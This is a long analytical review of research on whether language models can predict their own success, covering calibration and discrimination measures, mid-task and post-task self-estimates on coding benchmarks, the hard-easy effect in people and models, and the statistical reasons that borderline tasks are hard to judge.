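A model's predictions of how long tasks will take can be accurate on average even if they depend little on the task. When two slightly older models had to rebuild existing programs, both usually predicted about an hour and a half, and their predictions rose little with the actual duration. Claude Opus 4.8 looked well calibrated only because its typical guess happened to be close to its typical running time. It predicted 99 minutes on average and took 85, while GPT-5.5 predicted 72 minutes and took 17.5.

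### Estimates while the work goes on

A model that has read the code, tried a repair and seen the error messages has far more information than one that has read only the task. Barkan and colleagues expected models' estimates of their own success to improve as they worked, and tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of multi-step software repairs. They ran 499 of its 500 tasks with ten models, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls per task, and gave an estimate after every call and another after submitting its repair. The researchers could leave reasoning on for some of the models because the tasks were too long to solve in hidden reasoning.

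All ten models were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less overconfident. For only four models, the final estimate distinguished successes from failures significantly better than the estimate after the first tool call. The models that used reasoning did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse.

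The Sonnet models' AUROC rose early in the task and then fell below where it had started. Their estimates of success rose quickly on tasks they would solve, which at first separated those tasks from the ones they would fail. Estimates for the failed tasks also rose, but more slowly, and the gap later narrowed. Several Sonnet models then improved markedly when they reviewed the repair they had submitted. Most of the OpenAI models got better at telling the two groups apart as they worked.

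Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite change in confidence. They tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical repair changes about 107 lines across four files. A second copy of each model estimated the chance of success at three points during the work:

| Model (success rate) | Mean estimate at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps | AUROC at the same points |
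|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | 67%, 63%, 47% | 0.53, 0.51, 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | 87%, 80%, 67% | 0.49, 0.64, 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | 58%, 37%, 17% | 0.62, 0.52, 0.52 |

Claude's estimates went from 31 points too high to 10 points too low, but they became worse at separating successes from failures. Its confidence fell slightly more on the tasks it solved than on those it failed. As GPT's confidence fell, its mean estimate moved closer to its success rate, but its AUROC stayed near chance. Only Gemini became better at separating successes from failures, and it remained very overconfident.

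The two studies' results may differ because of how they asked the question. Barkan and colleagues questioned the model doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues showed the work to another copy of the model and prompted it to consider whether there were signs of confusion, which could make a long record of failed tests look alarming. The studies also used different models and tasks, so we can't tell from this comparison what caused the difference.

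Researchers can easily overrate mid-task estimates when they pool them. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) points out that a single score over every step of every task mixes foresight with the difficulty of the task and how far the agent has got. An agent could get a good pooled AUROC by giving high estimates on easy tasks, without ever noticing that an attempt was going wrong.

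In Yang and colleagues' study of simulated household robots, eight models judged their own progress and stated their confidence in each judgment. Across all runs, the AUROC for telling correct judgments from incorrect ones ranged from 0.53 to 0.93. Within individual runs, most models could still tell them apart to some extent, but the Gemini model was close to chance. The models' confidence was also better at separating correct from incorrect judgments about their current position than about the effect of their last step.

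### Reviewing the finished work

The same 100 software repairs let Kaddour and colleagues compare forecasts from before the work with reviews of the finished repair. For some reviews, they asked the model to find bugs before it gave its estimate. Each cell shows the mean estimate and the AUROC:

| Model (success rate) | Before the work | Ordinary review | Bug-finding review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | 70%, 0.62 | 73%, 0.58 | 61%, 0.55 |
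| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | 99%, 0.53 | 77%, 0.51 | 62%, 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | 64%, 0.64 | 61%, 0.55 | 47%, 0.64 |

Every mean estimate was far above the success rate. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed repairs were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful repairs were below 30%.

For all three models, the forecast made before the work distinguished successes from failures slightly better than the ordinary review did, even though the reviewer could see the finished repair. With 100 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for GPT's AUROC runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 afterwards, and none of the differences is statistically significant on its own. The result is good evidence that seeing the repair didn't help much, and weaker evidence that it made the judgments worse.

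#### Why more information might not help

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a finished repair makes a reviewer focus more on whether the code looks reasonable and less on how hard the task is. One task was to add support for a new dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work, the model estimated a 45% chance of success and gave the main risk as needing the exact name of a setting in another program. After seeing the repair, it judged the logic sound and raised its estimate to 82%, but the repair failed.

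When a model reviews its own work, there is another reason to expect this. A second copy of the model won't recognize a mistake that comes from a false belief they share. If the model is wrong about the name of the browser setting, the repair will contain the wrong name and the reviewer will accept it. The detail in the repair is therefore not independent evidence that it will work. Kadavath and colleagues similarly suggest that a model finds its own wrong answers plausible.

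GPT and Gemini were both overconfident whether they judged their own repairs or each other's, so simple favouritism towards their own work doesn't explain the overconfidence. On 25 tasks, GPT gave its own repairs an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%.

#### Asking for bugs

The bug-finding prompt reduced overconfidence for all three models. In one case, a repair was supposed to make a library website return an extra identifier for each book, but it failed. The ordinary reviewer saw a small, sensible change and gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer followed the data further, found that a later function would still leave the identifier out, and gave it 25%.

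Lowering all of a model's estimates equally can improve calibration without helping it tell failures from successes. This is roughly what happened with GPT, whose estimates fell by 11 points on successful repairs and 12 on failed ones. Kaddour and colleagues calibrated GPT much better by fitting a curve that converts stated probabilities into observed success rates. This reduced the calibration error of its ordinary reviews to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. But because GPT is poor at distinguishing successful repairs from failed ones, its estimates can only be that well calibrated if most of them are close to the overall success rate of 35%, so they would be of little use for choosing which repairs to check.

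The prompt may have helped the other two models tell failed repairs from successful ones. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on failed repairs and 5 on successful ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. With a sample of 100 tasks, these differences could still be due to chance. The closer review also cost about 52 cents per task instead of 23.

Even with the bug-finding prompt, the models' estimates were worse than using each model's average success rate every time. Their Brier scores were 0.31 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.26 for Claude, while the averages would have scored about 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20.

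#### Comparison with people

People are overconfident too, but they seem to learn more from making an attempt. Bittel, in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, describes a 2025 study in which Trent Cash and colleagues asked people and four chatbots to predict their scores on several tests, and afterwards to estimate how well they had done. The tests included answering trivia questions, predicting American football results and playing a game of identifying hand-drawn sketches. Both groups were overconfident at first and had broadly similar success rates. After the tests, the people lowered their estimates towards their real scores, while the chatbots tended to become more overconfident.

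Gemini was the most extreme case. It predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had identified more than 14. The researchers collected their data over two years, and newer models have since replaced the chatbots they tested, so the errors may be larger or smaller today.

An estimate of a total score doesn't show whether someone knows which answers were right. According to Barkan and colleagues, the chatbots in the study separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as people did, or better.

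### Do more capable models judge themselves better?

AI companies' own reports offer little evidence on this question. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the reports that accompany major model releases and finds that OpenAI's GPT-4 report was the last to include calibration curves. None of the later reports surveyed compares a model's confidence with its accuracy. The survey covers models up to GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, but not their successors. Most of the evidence on the models covered comes from outside researchers, who use different tasks and mostly ask for a model's confidence after it has answered.

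In several tests, larger or newer models predicted their own success better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, spatial reasoning, exact words from well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each model stated its confidence along with its answer. Within every family, the larger model of a generation had the better Brier score (lower is better). GPT-5 scored 0.117 with standard reasoning effort and 0.121 with high effort, compared with 0.141 with low effort.

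The best models in that test, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both scored 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. However, the Brier score rewards correct answers as well as good self-estimates. Gemini was right on 83% of the questions, so it would have scored about 0.14 by always stating 83% confidence. The volunteer was right on 71% and would have scored about 0.21 by always stating 71%. The volunteer's confidence therefore added considerably more information than Gemini's did.

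Newer models did not always score better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model newer than several others in the test, had the worst score, 0.367. Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.188, the expected score for a model that guesses at random and always states 25% confidence.

Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, provide a more direct comparison of generations. They asked 14 models 3,000 questions that the models would probably be unable to answer, including questions about invented people and about events after their training. Reasoning was off. When a model answered anyway, without hedging, the researchers compared its confidence with its accuracy. Newer models had lower calibration errors in each of these pairs:

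| Older model | Calibration error | Newer model | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.40 | Claude 5 Sonnet | 0.14 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.52 | Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.70 | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.37 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.46 | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.39 |

Half of the questions had no correct answer that a model could give, so these figures mainly show how confident the models were in answers they had made up, and don't show how well they would judge ordinary tasks. Newer models again did not always have lower error. Gemma 4 31B, a recent model from Google, had the highest, at 0.74.

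*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) asked 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, how confident they were that they had succeeded after they finished each agent task. Calibration improved noticeably in the recent models, particularly Claude. Discrimination, the ability to tell their successes from their failures, generally improved on τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. It did not generally improve on GAIA, a set of research tasks that require web browsing and other tools, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

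That study also shows how faulty tests can exaggerate overconfidence. An agent that solves a task and reports high confidence will appear overconfident if the answer key marks it wrong. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so the study's main results cover only the other 26. Calibration looked markedly better on those 26 than on the full set.

Models from the same period can differ greatly in how well their confidence matches their results. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested agents on answering questions from evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on nearly every answer and was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and slightly overconfident when other material obscured it. Models can also be underconfident. After rebuilding programs, Claude Opus 5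 usually rated its work below its test results, while GPT-5.6 Sol rated its own work too highly.

The evidence that greater capability improves self-estimates is therefore stronger for calibration than for discrimination, and some of the gain in calibration comes simply from a higher success rate. If a model keeps predicting 80% while its success rate rises from 40% to 70%, its overconfidence falls from 40 points to 10, even though it has become no better at judging itself. The same model will look badly overconfident again on harder tasks, as ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra did on open conjectures.

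Discrimination doesn't improve automatically like this, and it often remains weak on long coding tasks. Besides the results from Kaddour and colleagues, *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.57 for predicting failure from an agent's stated confidence.

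## Does a model's confidence follow changes in difficulty?

Psychologists have found that people tend to be overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. If language models show the same effect, their bias should be largest on hard tasks, not at the boundary between easy and hard.

### Hard and easy questions for people

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff published the best-known account of the effect in 1977. *Calibration of Probabilities*, a 1976 review by Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, had already described their experiments. People chose between two answers to a question and stated the chance that they had chosen correctly, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty.

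Two of the tasks were close to impossible. People had to judge whether a European or an Asian child had drawn a sketch, or whether a share price would be higher or lower three weeks later. They were right 53% and 47% of the time, and their stated confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

On other tasks, people's confidence fell as difficulty rose, but not by enough. Across 16 experiments, the share of right answers ranged from 43% to 92%, while mean confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. The correlation between the two was 0.91, so people clearly noticed that some tests were harder. Knowing a subject well made no difference to calibration beyond its effect on the score. Psychology students got 76% right on both psychology and general knowledge, and were about equally well calibrated on each.

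People show the same pattern when they predict their success before starting a task. In *Confidence Biases and Learning among Intuitive Bayesians*, Lévy-Garboua, Askari and Gazel (2017) had 410 people, most of them students, estimate their chances of passing each of three levels of an anagram game after a one-minute demonstration. They underestimated their chances at the easy first level, which 87% of them passed, and overestimated them when the task became difficult. Of the roughly 275 who chose to attempt the second level, only 85 passed.

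### How statistics can produce the pattern

Some overconfidence on hard tasks and underconfidence on easy ones can arise without any general tendency to overrate or underrate oneself. Suppose a judge gives every task a 70% chance of success, and 70% of the tasks succeed, so the judge is perfectly calibrated. If the hard half of the tasks succeeds 50% of the time and the easy half 90%, the judge looks 20 points overconfident on the hard half and 20 points underconfident on the easy half, only because it can't tell the two halves apart.

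Random error has a similar effect. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) used it to reconcile two seemingly contradictory findings. People looked underconfident when researchers sorted their judgments by true probability, and overconfident when they sorted them by stated probability.

The same judgments can look both underconfident and overconfident. In a simple example, half of the tasks have a 90% chance of success and half have a 10% chance. A judge gives the right figure for three quarters of each kind and the other figure for the rest. The tasks that really have a 90% chance then get a mean estimate of 70%, which looks underconfident. But only 70% of the tasks that the judge rates at 90% succeed, which looks overconfident.

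Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, describe two more causes. One is that the scale has ends. Nobody can state more than 100%, so when success is certain, any random error makes the estimate too low.

The other is that researchers often use the same results twice, first to decide which tasks are hard and then to measure overconfidence on them, and this can easily happen with language models. Suppose a model has exactly a 50% chance of success on every task and says so. If it attempts each task twice, it will fail both times on about a quarter of the tasks and succeed both times on another quarter. If researchers call the tasks it failed twice hard and the tasks it solved twice easy, the model will look 50 points overconfident on hard tasks and 50 points underconfident on easy ones, although every estimate was right. Researchers can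 avoid this by sorting the tasks with one set of attempts and measuring overconfidence on another.

In 17 of their own data sets, Juslin and colleagues found that overconfidence rose by 6.3 points for every ten-point fall in the share of right answers. After they corrected for the ends of the scale and the double use of results, the rise shrank to 2.0 points, which they couldn't distinguish statistically from zero. They warned that each correction rests on assumptions whose errors might add up.

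The choice of questions also mattered. Juslin and colleagues collected 35 sets of questions that researchers had drawn at random from a defined field, such as all countries. People were overconfident by 1 percentage point on these sets, compared with 9 points on 95 other sets. Mean confidence was 73% for both groups. People who write quizzes like surprising facts, so they may include too many questions where a sensible guess is wrong.

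*The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence* (Merkle, 2009) works out the mathematical conditions for the effect and concludes that all types of judges show it almost all of the time. We should therefore expect a language model to show some hard-easy effect, and the size of the effect is more informative than its presence.

Harvey (1997) objected that people who call overconfidence an artefact of random error seem to mean something quite different by "overconfidence" from what psychologists had set out to explain. Whether it is an artefact also matters less to someone who has to rely on the estimates. If a user gives only hard tasks to the judge who always says 70%, half of those tasks will fail, whatever the reason for the error.

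### Eleven models on easy and hard tests

Michael and colleagues looked for the effect in eleven models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.1. All are well behind today's best models. Across six sets of questions, the models' mean confidence was 88% and they were right 79% of the time. The averages for four of the sets show how much the bias varied:

| Question set | Mean confidence | Right answers | Overconfidence |
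|---|---|---|---|
| Science trivia | 91% | 96% | −5 points |
| Reading passages | 82% | 94% | −12 points |
| True-or-false trivia | 92% | 82% | +10 points |
| Logic puzzles | 84% | 59% | +25 points |

The overall overconfidence of 9 points therefore depends on which tests the researchers included. With more science trivia and fewer logic puzzles, the same models would have looked better calibrated or even underconfident.

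The logic puzzles, from the American law school admission test, were harder for some models than for others. Four models solved 95% to 97% of them, with a mean confidence of 94%. The other seven solved 37% on average, with a mean confidence of 78%. The two groups differed by 59 points in success but only 16 in confidence. However, the models may also differ in how they state confidence.

Comparing tests has a similar weakness, since the tests differ in more than difficulty. The models did about equally well on science trivia and reading passages, but were 9 points less confident about the passages. To isolate the effect of difficulty, the researchers needed questions of one kind that varied only in difficulty.

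### Guessing when someone will die

Michael and colleagues built such a test, called *LifeEval*. It works as follows:

1. They tell the model a person's sex and the age the person has reached, for example that an American man has lived at least 25 years.
2. The model guesses the age at which he will die, such as 78.
3. It also states the chance that its guess is within a given distance of the truth, which is 1, 5, 10 or 20 years.
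4. The researchers calculate the true chance from official US life tables. For a guess of 78 and a distance of 5 years, they add up the chances that a man who has reached 25 will die at each age from 73 to 83.
5. They compare the true chance with the stated one.

Most experiments have to estimate the success probability from a few attempts, but here the life tables give it for every guess. Luck in individual outcomes therefore has no effect, and nobody has to use the same results twice.

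The models' guesses were nearly as good as possible. The best guess for each question would have been right 56.8% of the time on average. Models sold as reasoning models reached 54.2%, and ordinary chat models 52.8%. Nearly all of the difference between the two groups was in their confidence.

When the guess had to be within one year, the models' mean confidence was 34.2% and their true chance of being right was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, their mean confidence was 80.5% and their true chance was 92.0%. The true chance rose by 82 points from the hardest questions to the easiest, while confidence rose by 46.

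The effect was much stronger in the chat models. For every ten-point fall in the best achievable chance, their overconfidence rose by 7.3 points on average, compared with 1.7 points for the reasoning models. Claude Haiku 3, a small chat model, had the largest rise, at 10.0 points. Its confidence averaged 80% and hardly depended on whether its answer had to be within one year or twenty. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had the smallest rise, at 0.5 points. The correlation between confidence and the true chance averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models.

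#### How much of this is statistics?

Unlike the constant judge who said 70%, a model answering LifeEval has a way to tell hard tasks from easy ones, because the question specifies whether the guess must be within 1 year or 20. A model whose confidence barely changes is ignoring this information.

Random error could still pull the averages towards the middle of the scale, but it would have to be very large. Suppose a model knows the true chance but sometimes states a random number between 0% and 100% instead. To produce the averages above, it would have to do so on 61% of the one-year questions but only 27% of the 20-year ones. A single rate of random answers doesn't fit both averages, so the models also seem to overstate the chance in general. The reasoning models' results show that a large hard-easy effect isn't inevitable when the difficulty is visible.

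Some models may have remembered the life tables from their training. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 check the written reasoning for signs of this, and it found strong evidence in 22% of all answers. The figure was over 70% for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so memory may explain much of their excellent results. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed strong evidence in just one answer, and its overconfidence still rose by only 1.8 points for each ten-point fall. When the researchers kept only the answers with no sign of memorised figures, the hard-easy effect remained and was still far stronger in the chat models.

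LifeEval tests whether a model's confidence changes with difficulty that anyone could see in the question. It doesn't test whether the model knows its own abilities, because no model could know exactly when a stranger will die. In a software repair, much of the difficulty is hidden, so a model may again have an excuse for giving every task the same confidence.

### Asking for an estimate without an answer

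A model's confidence may follow difficulty better if the model doesn't answer the question first. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* They gave three models from 2024 multiple-choice questions, in groups of ten, on physics, chemistry and biology at high-school, college and expert level. They based the experiment on the psychologists Moore and Healy's work with people.

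In one version, the model answered all ten questions and estimated how many it had got right. In the other, which the researchers call *answer-free confidence estimation*, it read the questions and estimated how many it could answer, then answered them in response to a separate prompt. The table shows the calibration error, in percentage points, on a hard subject (expert physics) and an easy one (college biology). The models got 24% to 41% of the physics questions right and 89% to 95% of the biology questions.

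| Model | Expert physics: with answers | Expert physics: answer-free | College biology: with answers | College biology: answer-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 46 | 17 | 5 | 17 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 65 | 17 | 8 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 32 | 21 | 5 | 4 |

Without answers, all three models did better on the hard subject, but Llama and Claude became underconfident on the easy one and did worse. Those two models' confidence stayed fairly flat whatever the difficulty. The new prompt mostly lowered it from a high level, which helps on hard questions and hurts on easy ones. GPT-4o's estimates became more sensitive to difficulty, though still less so than those of the people in Moore and Healy's study.

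GPT-4o also tried 100 open-ended questions from each of two other tests. It got 74% right on the easier test and between 31% and 36% on the harder one, depending on the prompt. When it gave its confidence along with each answer, its mean confidence rose from 77% on the easier test to 87% on the harder one, when it should have fallen. When it gave its confidence without answering, the mean fell from 75% to 25%.

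Xu and colleagues suggest that producing an answer interferes with judging difficulty, so the model gives a typical figure instead, though they acknowledge that they don't know the mechanism. A model's estimate that it will get six out of ten questions right doesn't identify the four it will get wrong.

The models' confidence also changed when the difficulty did not. They gave higher estimates when told to act as an expert in the subject than when told to act as a layman, although their accuracy stayed about the same.

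### Adding clues to the same question

Another way to vary difficulty is to keep the answer fixed and add information. For *GRACE*, a test with 243 quiz questions, Sung, Fleisig and colleagues (2025) hired experienced writers to produce a series of clues for each question, starting obscure and ending easy. In live contests, human teams and models competed to interrupt with the right answer. One question began with an artist who had used a relative's genetic samples to clone a missing body part, and ended with a Dutch painter's self-portraits with a bandaged ear. GPT-4o interrupted early with "Rodin statues", while a human team waited and answered correctly.

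A model interrupted with an answer when its confidence passed a threshold that the researchers had set using older questions. They calculated the confidence from the probabilities of the words in the model's answer. GPT-4 and GPT-4o interrupted with wrong answers much more often than the human teams. All the models were overconfident early on, when the clues were still hard.

The models were also too hesitant when they were right. In a separate test with 15 people, those who had the right answer were more than 50% likely to interrupt on most questions, while the models stayed below 45%. As more clues appeared, people with the right answer became more likely to interrupt, but the models became less likely to.

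However, the questions were designed to bring out these faults. The writers could see the guesses and confidence of an older model, GPT-3.5, as they worked. They were encouraged to include clues that led it to confident wrong answers, and were required to keep its confidence in right answers low until the last two sentences of each question. Sung and colleagues therefore show that newer models share weaknesses with GPT-3.5, but not how common those weaknesses are on ordinary questions.

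### Where the largest bias falls

Estimates can go wrong here in two ways. They can respond too little to difficulty, and they can be too high in general. A simple formula separates the two. It uses the log-odds of a probability, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about −2.2 at 10%:

logit(stated) = 0.5 × logit(true) + 0.8

Multiplying by 0.5 halves the response to difficulty, which we can call *compression*. Adding 0.8 raises every estimate, which we can call *lift*. Both numbers are invented for illustration, but Lichtenstein and colleagues were exploring straight lines on this scale as early as 1976. A task with a true chance of 10% has log-odds of −2.2. Half of that plus 0.8 is −0.3, which corresponds to a stated chance of 43%.

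The table shows the stated chance, with the bias in percentage points in brackets, for the full formula and for each of its parts alone:

| True chance | Compression and lift | Compression only | Lift only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% (+33) | 25% (+15) | 20% (+10) |
| 50% | 69% (+19) | 50% (0) | 69% (+19) |
| 95% | 91% (−4) | 81% (−14) | 98% (+3) |

The bias is largest near the boundary only with lift alone, when it peaks at about 20 points at a true chance of 40%. With compression alone, there is no bias at 50%. With both lift and compression, the bias is much larger on the hard task than at the boundary. It peaks at about 33 points for tasks with a true chance near 14%, falls to zero at 83%, and turns into slight underconfidence above that.

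The LifeEval averages suggest compression with some lift. A curve of this form through the one-year and 20-year averages multiplies the log-odds by 0.44 and adds 0.34. It would turn a true chance of 50% into a stated 58%, a bias of 8 points, compared with 25 points on the one-year questions. This is only a rough guide, because it treats averages over many questions and eleven models as if each came from one model answering one question.

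Fitting such a curve to a single model takes a lot of data. Lichtenstein and colleagues simulated a judge who says 20% when the true chance is 35%, and 80% when it is 70%. In their preliminary results, this judge's chance of looking perfectly calibrated on a 100-question test could be as high as one half.

Agents working on command-line tasks seem to behave differently from the chat models in LifeEval. In *Blind Spots*, the models' mean estimates fell almost as much as their success rates between the easier and harder task sets, so their overconfidence hardly changed. This pattern is closer to lift than to compression. If it also held for individual tasks, the largest bias would be nearer the boundary.

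## Why should borderline tasks be the hardest to judge?

There are six reasons to expect problems with judging borderline tasks, and all six would affect even a judge that didn't overrate itself. They cause different kinds of problems, some of which would remain even if every estimate were exactly right.

### Noise in a single attempt

Suppose a forecaster knows the exact success probability of every task and states it. With probability p the attempt succeeds, and the squared error is (1 − p)². Otherwise it fails, and the squared error is p². The expected Brier score is therefore:

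p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

If a model has probability p of succeeding at a task and forecasts exactly p, its expected Brier score is p(1 − p), where lower is better. This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0475 at p = 0.95. On tasks where p is 0.5, forecasting p exactly scores no better than answering 50% to everything.

The forecaster is still calibrated, because half of the tasks it rates at 50% do succeed. A worse Brier score on borderline tasks also doesn't mean that the estimates are worse. Suppose another forecaster says 50% for a task with a 95% chance of success. Its estimate is off by 45 percentage points, and its expected score is 0.45² + 0.0475 = 0.25. A forecaster that correctly says 50% for a task with a 50% chance of success gets the same expected score. To compare estimates across levels of difficulty, researchers have to subtract p(1 − p) from the score, and they need repeated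 attempts at each task to estimate p, its chance of success.

Real agents produce a lot of this noise. *MultiVerse* (2026), a test of agents that carry out everyday tasks with tools, ran 12 models on 396 tasks, three times in each of five harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). The three runs gave mixed results for 32.6% of the combinations of model, harness and task, compared with the 75% expected if every task had been a coin flip. If p is the chance of success, the chance of a mixed result in three independent runs is 3p(1 − p). The average of p(1 − p) was therefore about 0.11, which is also the Brier score a perfect forecaster would have had. The models succeeded in 49% of attempts, so a forecast of 49% every time would have scored 0.25. Slightly more than half of the variation in outcomes was therefore predictable in principle.

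The noise persists even at temperature 0. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same set of software repairs, and their scores varied at least as much at temperature 0 as at higher temperatures.

### Small misjudgements matter more in the middle

Errors in the estimates themselves may also be larger near the boundary. The usual argument for this comes from the *Rasch model*, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch developed for analysing tests. It places a test-taker's ability and a question's difficulty on one scale, and gives the chance of a right answer as:

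p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its probability of success, p, is one half. As ability rises, p follows an S-shaped logistic curve, which is steepest in the middle and nearly flat close to 0 and 1. The slope is p(1 − p), so the curve is about five times as steep at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.95.

Suppose a model knows its own ability but misjudges a task's difficulty by one unit. Its estimates would be:

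| True p | Estimate if it overrates the difficulty | Estimate if it underrates the difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 13% |
| 50% | 27% | 73% |
| 95% | 87.5% | 98% |

The same misjudgement causes an error of 23 points at the 50% boundary but at most 7.5 points at 5% or 95%. If errors in judged difficulty are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one unit, the root-mean-square error of the estimate is about 21 points at 50% and 7 points at 95%.

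This error, unlike the noise in single attempts, would shrink if the model judged difficulty better. It is also much harder to see in a Brier score, because at p = 0.5 a typical error of 21 percentage points adds only 0.04 to the 0.25 that comes from noise.

Researchers already use the Rasch model to check self-estimates. In *Latent Confidence Alignment for LLM Self-Assessment*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave 100 medical questions to 20 language models with five prompts, and treated each pairing of model and prompt as a separate test-taker. This let them compare a language model's stated chance of error with the chance estimated by the Rasch model, instead of with a single right or wrong answer. Ninety of the questions fitted the Rasch curve acceptably, and none of the rest fitted it very badly.

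The Rasch model assumes that the curve is equally steep for every question. A common extension multiplies the gap between ability and difficulty by a number that can differ from question to question. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) applies this extension to language models. If the number is 2, underrating the difficulty by one unit raises the estimated chance of success from 50% to 88%. If it is 0.5, the estimate rises only to 62%. So misjudging the difficulty of a borderline task changes the estimate less when success depends only weakly on ability.

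#### Task length as difficulty

METR, a non-profit research organisation, measures the difficulty of software tasks by how long they take a human professional. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) fitted a logistic curve to each model's success rate against the logarithm of this time. Tasks that a model completed 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than those it completed 50% of the time. On such a curve, a task about three times as long is one unit harder. A model that thinks a borderline task is three times longer than it is would therefore estimate its chance of success at about 27% instead of 50%.

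These curves average over many tasks, and individual tasks can behave very differently. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. If a model's chance of success depended only on a task's length, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should have been all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83%. Many tasks of a length at which a model succeeds half the time on average must therefore be opaque, meaning the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails them.

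Running each task twice helps to reveal whether a model's success varies from run to run or only from task to task, as Zhao shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026). Where the curve is at 50%, the model will succeed in both runs on a quarter of the tasks if it has an even chance on each one, but on half of them if it always solves some and never solves the others.

Length can also be a poor guide to difficulty near the boundary. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally difficult for the models. If a model's boundary lies in that range, misjudging a task's length should hardly affect its estimate of difficulty.

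### Sorting tasks around a threshold

People often need a decision rather than a probability, such as whether to hand over a task. Suppose someone hands over every task that the model rates above a threshold. Suppose also that the model's errors in judging difficulty follow a normal distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation of one unit. The table shows how often tasks that belong above the threshold end up below it, and which tasks these are for two different thresholds:

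| Position of the task | Chance of ending up on the wrong side | Its p, with a threshold of 50% | Its p, with a threshold of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barely above the threshold | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| One standard deviation above | 16% | 73% | 96% |
| Two standard deviations above | 2.3% | 88% | 99% |

Better judgement makes the difficult region narrower but doesn't remove it. If the standard deviation falls to half a unit, a task with a p of 73% is two standard deviations above the 50% threshold, so the model puts it on the wrong side 2.3% of the time instead of 16%. The model still puts a task right at the threshold on the wrong side half the time.

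The difficult region also moves with the threshold. If someone requires a 90% chance of success, a task with p = 0.5 is easy to judge, because it lies 2.2 standard deviations below the threshold and the model would wrongly accept it only 1.4% of the time.

A small error in the estimate can also cause a sorting mistake. If p is 51% and the model estimates 49%, the task ends up on the wrong side of a 50% threshold, even though the estimate is off by only two percentage points. How much the mistake matters is a separate question.

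### Telling similar tasks apart

AUROC falls when all the tasks have similar chances of success, even for a judge who knows every p exactly.

Suppose the success probabilities range evenly from 0 to 1. A task with a p of 0.8 is four times as likely to succeed as one with a p of 0.2, so tasks with a high p are over-represented among the successes. Their density at each p is 2p, and the density of the failures is 2(1 − p). A randomly chosen success has a p above any given value r with probability 1 − r². Averaging this over the failures gives the AUROC:

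∫₀¹ 2(1 − r)(1 − r²) dr = 5/6 ≈ 0.83

It falls short of 1 because some tasks with a low p succeed by luck, and some with a high p fail.

Stern (2023), in *Alternatives to the ROC Curve AUC and C-statistic for Risk Prediction Models*, derives the general formula for probabilities that are evenly spread over a range of width w around a mean m:

AUROC = 1/2 + w / (12m(1 − m))

For tasks with p between 0.4 and 0.6, w is 0.2 and m is 0.5, so the AUROC is only 0.57. The judge's estimates are as accurate as before, but the tasks differ little in p. On the full range, p averages 0.67 for successes and 0.33 for failures. On the narrow range, the averages are 0.507 and 0.493.

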